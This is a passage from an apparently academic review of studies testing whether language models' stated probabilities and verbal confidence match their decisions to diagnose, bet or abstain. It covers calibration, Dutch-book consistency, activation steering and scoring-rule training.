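Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model's behaviour matches that of some agent of roughly this kind that believes the reported probabilities. They describe meeting the conditions as closer to a failure to refute the report than to proof of a belief, since a capable deceiver could also meet them. Their first condition is weaker than decision sufficiency. A model that refused to diagnose patients with long records would meet it if length had nothing to do with illness, although the report would not fully predict the model's choices. A model that fails the first condition also lacks decision sufficiency, provided the other features include everything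 the model can read about the patient.

The experiments covered structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases per task. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning. For each case, the model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To gauge the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's medical condition from the reported probability, then calculated how much the squared error fell when they added the model's action. The average reduction was 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The failures were therefore small on average for the stronger models, though the reduction for DeepSeek-R1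 reached 22% on heart disease. Recalibrating the reports did not remove the failures. On the second condition, only Llama's choices about fever clearly moved the wrong way.

These failures could occur even if the same belief produced both the reports and the actions. For example, if a model's credence is 0.34 and it writes "30%", its action may reflect some of the information lost in rounding.

In another test, the prompt said that the probability would be scored by squared error. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports about as much as asking again did. Both an already honest forecaster and a system that ignored incentives would behave this way.

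### One hidden number behind many responses

Smolin and Wilder allow for rounding and other noise by treating each response as an imperfect reading of a hidden degree of belief, z. For a yes-or-no decision, their model is

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)]

with β greater than zero, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Each decision has its own α and β. The stated probability is a noisy reading of z itself, which fixes the scale. Besides screening for kidney disease, they tested language models on predicting the results of social science experiments and on Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a secret role.

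For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some responses put the remaining responses in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. The stated probability alone achieved over 90% of this improvement over chance, which is 50%. For example, if all the other responses together gave 90% accuracy and the stated probability gave 87%, the share would be 37/40, or 92.5%.

Because α and β can differ for each decision, good predictions don't show that a model acts on the number it states. Both versions of the quiz model would yield good predictions. But Smolin and Wilder also varied the stakes. They told models to act above a probability of 33%, or that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win 2 points or lose 1. These instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected points. They then worked out the value of z at which each model was as likely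 to act as not.

GPT-5.6 Terra's implied thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three versions. Qwen3 32B's and Gemma 3 4B's were further off, and weaker models often had a higher confidence threshold for placing a bet than for taking an equivalent action. GPT-5.6 Terra's results are the best evidence so far that a model's choices follow the probability it would state, even when it hasn't just stated it, but they concern outside events rather than the model's own answers.

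### Bets against inconsistent reports

If a model's reports all come from a single set of credences, they should also be consistent with one another. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts them. De Finetti proved that betting odds allow a Dutch book exactly when they break the laws of probability. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be vulnerable to Dutch books, since they can give different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences.

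Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how vulnerable language models are to sets of bets that guarantee a loss. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate conversation. In one case, a model reported 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges and 81.67% for the two combined. At prices matching these reports, a trader who bought a third of a unit of each separate bet and sold a third of a unit of the combined one would gain 0.011, whatever the stock did.

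The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100, while Brier losses ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The squared-gap identity helps to explain why the losses varied so much less. If each of the three reports in the example is 0.011 away from its optimal value, correcting them would lower the average Brier loss by only about 0.0001. A scoring rule applied to one report at a time therefore penalizes small inconsistencies very little.

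GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions at once, and increased when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. The way researchers ask affects the numbers, so the model evidently doesn't take them from a fixed list of credences.

This tells us less about whether reports guide choices. The models placed no bets, and Andrews and Sarkar say that consistency is a property of the responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Yamin and colleagues also tested their four models for a kind of probabilistic consistency, and the models that did well on decisions weren't necessarily the more consistent ones. People also break the laws of probability, but they still act on how likely they think things are.

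### Withholding doubtful answers

To test whether a model acts on its confidence in its own answers, the natural choice to study is whether it submits or withholds them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studies this choice in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and the researchers recorded the models' log-probability and verbal confidence. In the second, the models received the same questions and could abstain.

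GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier log-probability confidence, which the researchers had calibrated, predicted these decisions much better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

In all four models, verbal confidence and log-probability confidence each helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other, so neither measure had decision sufficiency. Verbal confidence improved the prediction even though it was worse than log-probability confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

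In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's activations as it considered new questions, using the difference between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases that it had answered correctly. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they steered it towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when they steered it towards high confidence, compared with 28.2% without steering.

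This shows that the altered state affects the decision, but it's less clear that the state is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option, so pushing Gemma in that direction could directly lower its tendency to abstain. Their finding that 67% of the effect passed through a shift of probability from abstaining to answering isn't very informative either, since that shift is nearly the same as the decision.

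In the final phase, the instructions gave a confidence threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not switch from answering to abstaining when it passed their confidence. With 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best at the 100% threshold.

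In other experiments, models responded much less to the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point and a mistake lost up to 100. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

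On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, submitting an answer is worthwhile only when confidence is above 91%. At penalties of 10 or more, only 19% of the model's decisions were consistent with its stated confidence.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if it had used its stated confidence to decide which answers to submit. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004, but all ten of the improved scores at these penalties were still below 0, the score for never answering. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives better evidence that models leave useful information unused. Averaged over all the penalties, GPT-5-mini's score there rose from 0.25 to 0.32, well above 0.

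The prompt's request for the model's "best answer" may be partly responsible. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that wording can matter far more than stakes. In Moon's version of the rule, withholding an answer earns t points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, so a model should answer when its probability of being right is above t. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t at 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

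Without the line, some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one. This happened on up to 40% of one model's questions. A model that applied the stated rule with a fixed credence could not produce this pattern.

Moon also tested whether the models would follow the rule when they didn't have to assess themselves. Moon showed each model its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, and asked it to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037, so these models could not apply the rule even when the probability was supplied. When a small model keeps answering despite a high penalty, its reported confidence may therefore still be its credence, because the model may be unable to carry out the instruction.

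That explanation is less convincing for the strongest models, because GPT-5.6 Terra followed thresholds closely for outside events. None of these studies included the same test of a similarly strong model on its own answers.

### Confidence and commitment

Verbal confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts whether the model is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a two-stage task. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that a decision would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

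The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, without written reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each of the eight combinations of model and question set, Kumaran calculated how often a committed answer had higher confidence than an abandoned one, then subtracted how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one. When models rated their confidence by choosing a phrase, the difference was 5 to 26 percentage points. For calibrated log-probability confidence, it was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations.

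We should expect a positive difference if the report expresses a credence, even a perfectly calibrated one. For example, the quiz model that reports from both features and acts on its report always ranks committed answers above abandoned ones. But it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones only 79% of the time, because some well-supported answers are wrong. The difference is 0.21, even though the reports are the best its features allow.

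Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing whatever verbal confidence shares with log-probability confidence, then checking what the remainder predicts. The table gives the median results for this procedure and its reverse across the eight combinations. Chance is 50%.

| Measure | Ranking accuracy of the remainder for the decision | Ranking accuracy of the remainder for correctness |
|---|---|---|
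| Verbal confidence, after removing log-probability confidence | 64% | 49% |
| Log-probability confidence, after removing verbal confidence | 63% | 69% |

The part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence doesn't share helps predict what the model will do, but it gives almost no information about whether the model is right. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer as well as evidence about it. He argues that if verbal confidence were just a noisy reading of that evidence, the unshared part would predict neither what the model does nor whether it is right.

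That argument works if the noise arises only when the model writes its rating. If the noise is already in the state that guides the decision, the remainder will predict the decision and not the truth, which is what Kumaran found. Similarly, the mistakes in a person's credences affect what she does without helping her to be right. The results are therefore compatible with verbal confidence expressing an inaccurate credence. Kumaran doesn't deny that verbal confidence is a kind of confidence.

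In several of the eight combinations, the remainder was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A systematic mistake, such as too much trust in answers that sound familiar, could cause this, but random mistakes wouldn't. The two requests are also similar, since in both the model has to judge an answer already in the text. Some of the agreement between them may come from how models respond to such requests.

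Four models that reason in writing showed much the same pattern. The difference was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16. Log-probability confidence is a poorer measure of the evidence in these models, because much of the uncertainty is settled during the reasoning.

Kumaran then applied a probe to Gemma 4's activations at the position just after the answer, where earlier experiments on Gemma 3 had located the evaluation behind verbal confidence. The probe predicted the later decision with a ranking accuracy of 94%, before Gemma had received any request to decide. A similar probe for correctness reached only 66%, and the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. The model's confidence measures combined predicted the decision about 12 percentage points less well than the decision probe, so the verbal report again lacked decision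 sufficiency.

To test for a causal link, Kumaran found the direction that separated high from low verbal confidence in these activations and removed the part it shared with log-probability confidence. He then pushed Gemma's activations along the remaining direction at the moment of decision. Gemma abstained more when pushed towards low confidence and less when pushed towards high confidence. The second effect was smaller, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions without any push.

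This is the most direct evidence that a state connected to verbal confidence also guides a choice, and it supports the credence view for prompted reports. But it comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for verbal and log-probability confidence were too similar to separate. The experiment also doesn't show that the written rating causes the decision, and Kumaran claims only that both draw on a shared state.

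### When a scoring rule could separate reports from choices

If a model's prompted reports express a state that guides its choices but predicts the truth poorly, training the model on a scoring rule could weaken the connection between its reports and its choices. This is an inference from the mathematics and from experiments on prompted models, since none of these studies compared a model's choices before and after such training.

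In an extreme case, a model's readiness to commit is 0.9 for half its answers and 0.3 for the other half. It submits the first half and withholds the second, but 60% of the answers in each half are correct. If it reports its readiness, its average Brier loss is 0.33. If it reports 60% every time, its loss is 0.24. The scoring rule therefore rewards the model for replacing a report that perfectly predicts its choices with one that doesn't help predict them. The improvement of 0.09 is the mean squared difference between the two reports.

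Real models are less extreme. In every combination that Kumaran tested, models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so readiness to commit carries some information about whether an answer is correct. If 65% of the submitted answers and 55% of the withheld ones were correct, the best report based on readiness alone would be 65% for a submitted answer and 55% for a withheld one. Those numbers would no longer equal the state that guided the choices, but that state could still be inferred from them. The connection between the reports and that state would weaken further if the network had better evidence about correctness elsewhere and learned to use that instead.

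The conflict disappears if training changes the internal state as well as the report. The easiest way for training to improve the reports might be to make the network's evaluation just after the answer more accurate. If the network's choices still depended on that evaluation, they would improve too, even though training had not rewarded them. Kumaran suggests aiming for this, with training that ties the internal state more closely to correctness while keeping its influence on behaviour.

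Developers could also reward the choices themselves, for example with the threshold rule that gave a second derivation of the RLCR reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model scored by this rule should answer when its probability of being correct, p, is above the threshold. If the same information is available for the report and the choice, a proper scoring rule for the report and the threshold rule for the choice both favour using the same p. But Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds, and the model did not follow unfamiliar ones consistently, which suggests that this approach may be hard in practice.

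An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would start with a model that already responds to penalties and locate the internal state that shifts its decisions, as Kumaran did in Gemma 4. They would record the confidence the model reports in its answers. In separate conversations that never ask for a confidence, they would record whether it submits those answers under several different penalties for a wrong answer. Then they would train one copy on a proper scoring rule, with its answers held fixed, and a control copy to repeat its original reports.

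The new questions that matter most would be those where the trained copy's reported probability differs enough from the original model's to justify a different choice. If the copy still made the original's choices, and altering the state that guides action changed those choices but not the reports, training would have separated the reports from that state. If the copy's choices changed to match its new reports, and altering the state changed both, training would have changed the model's credence.
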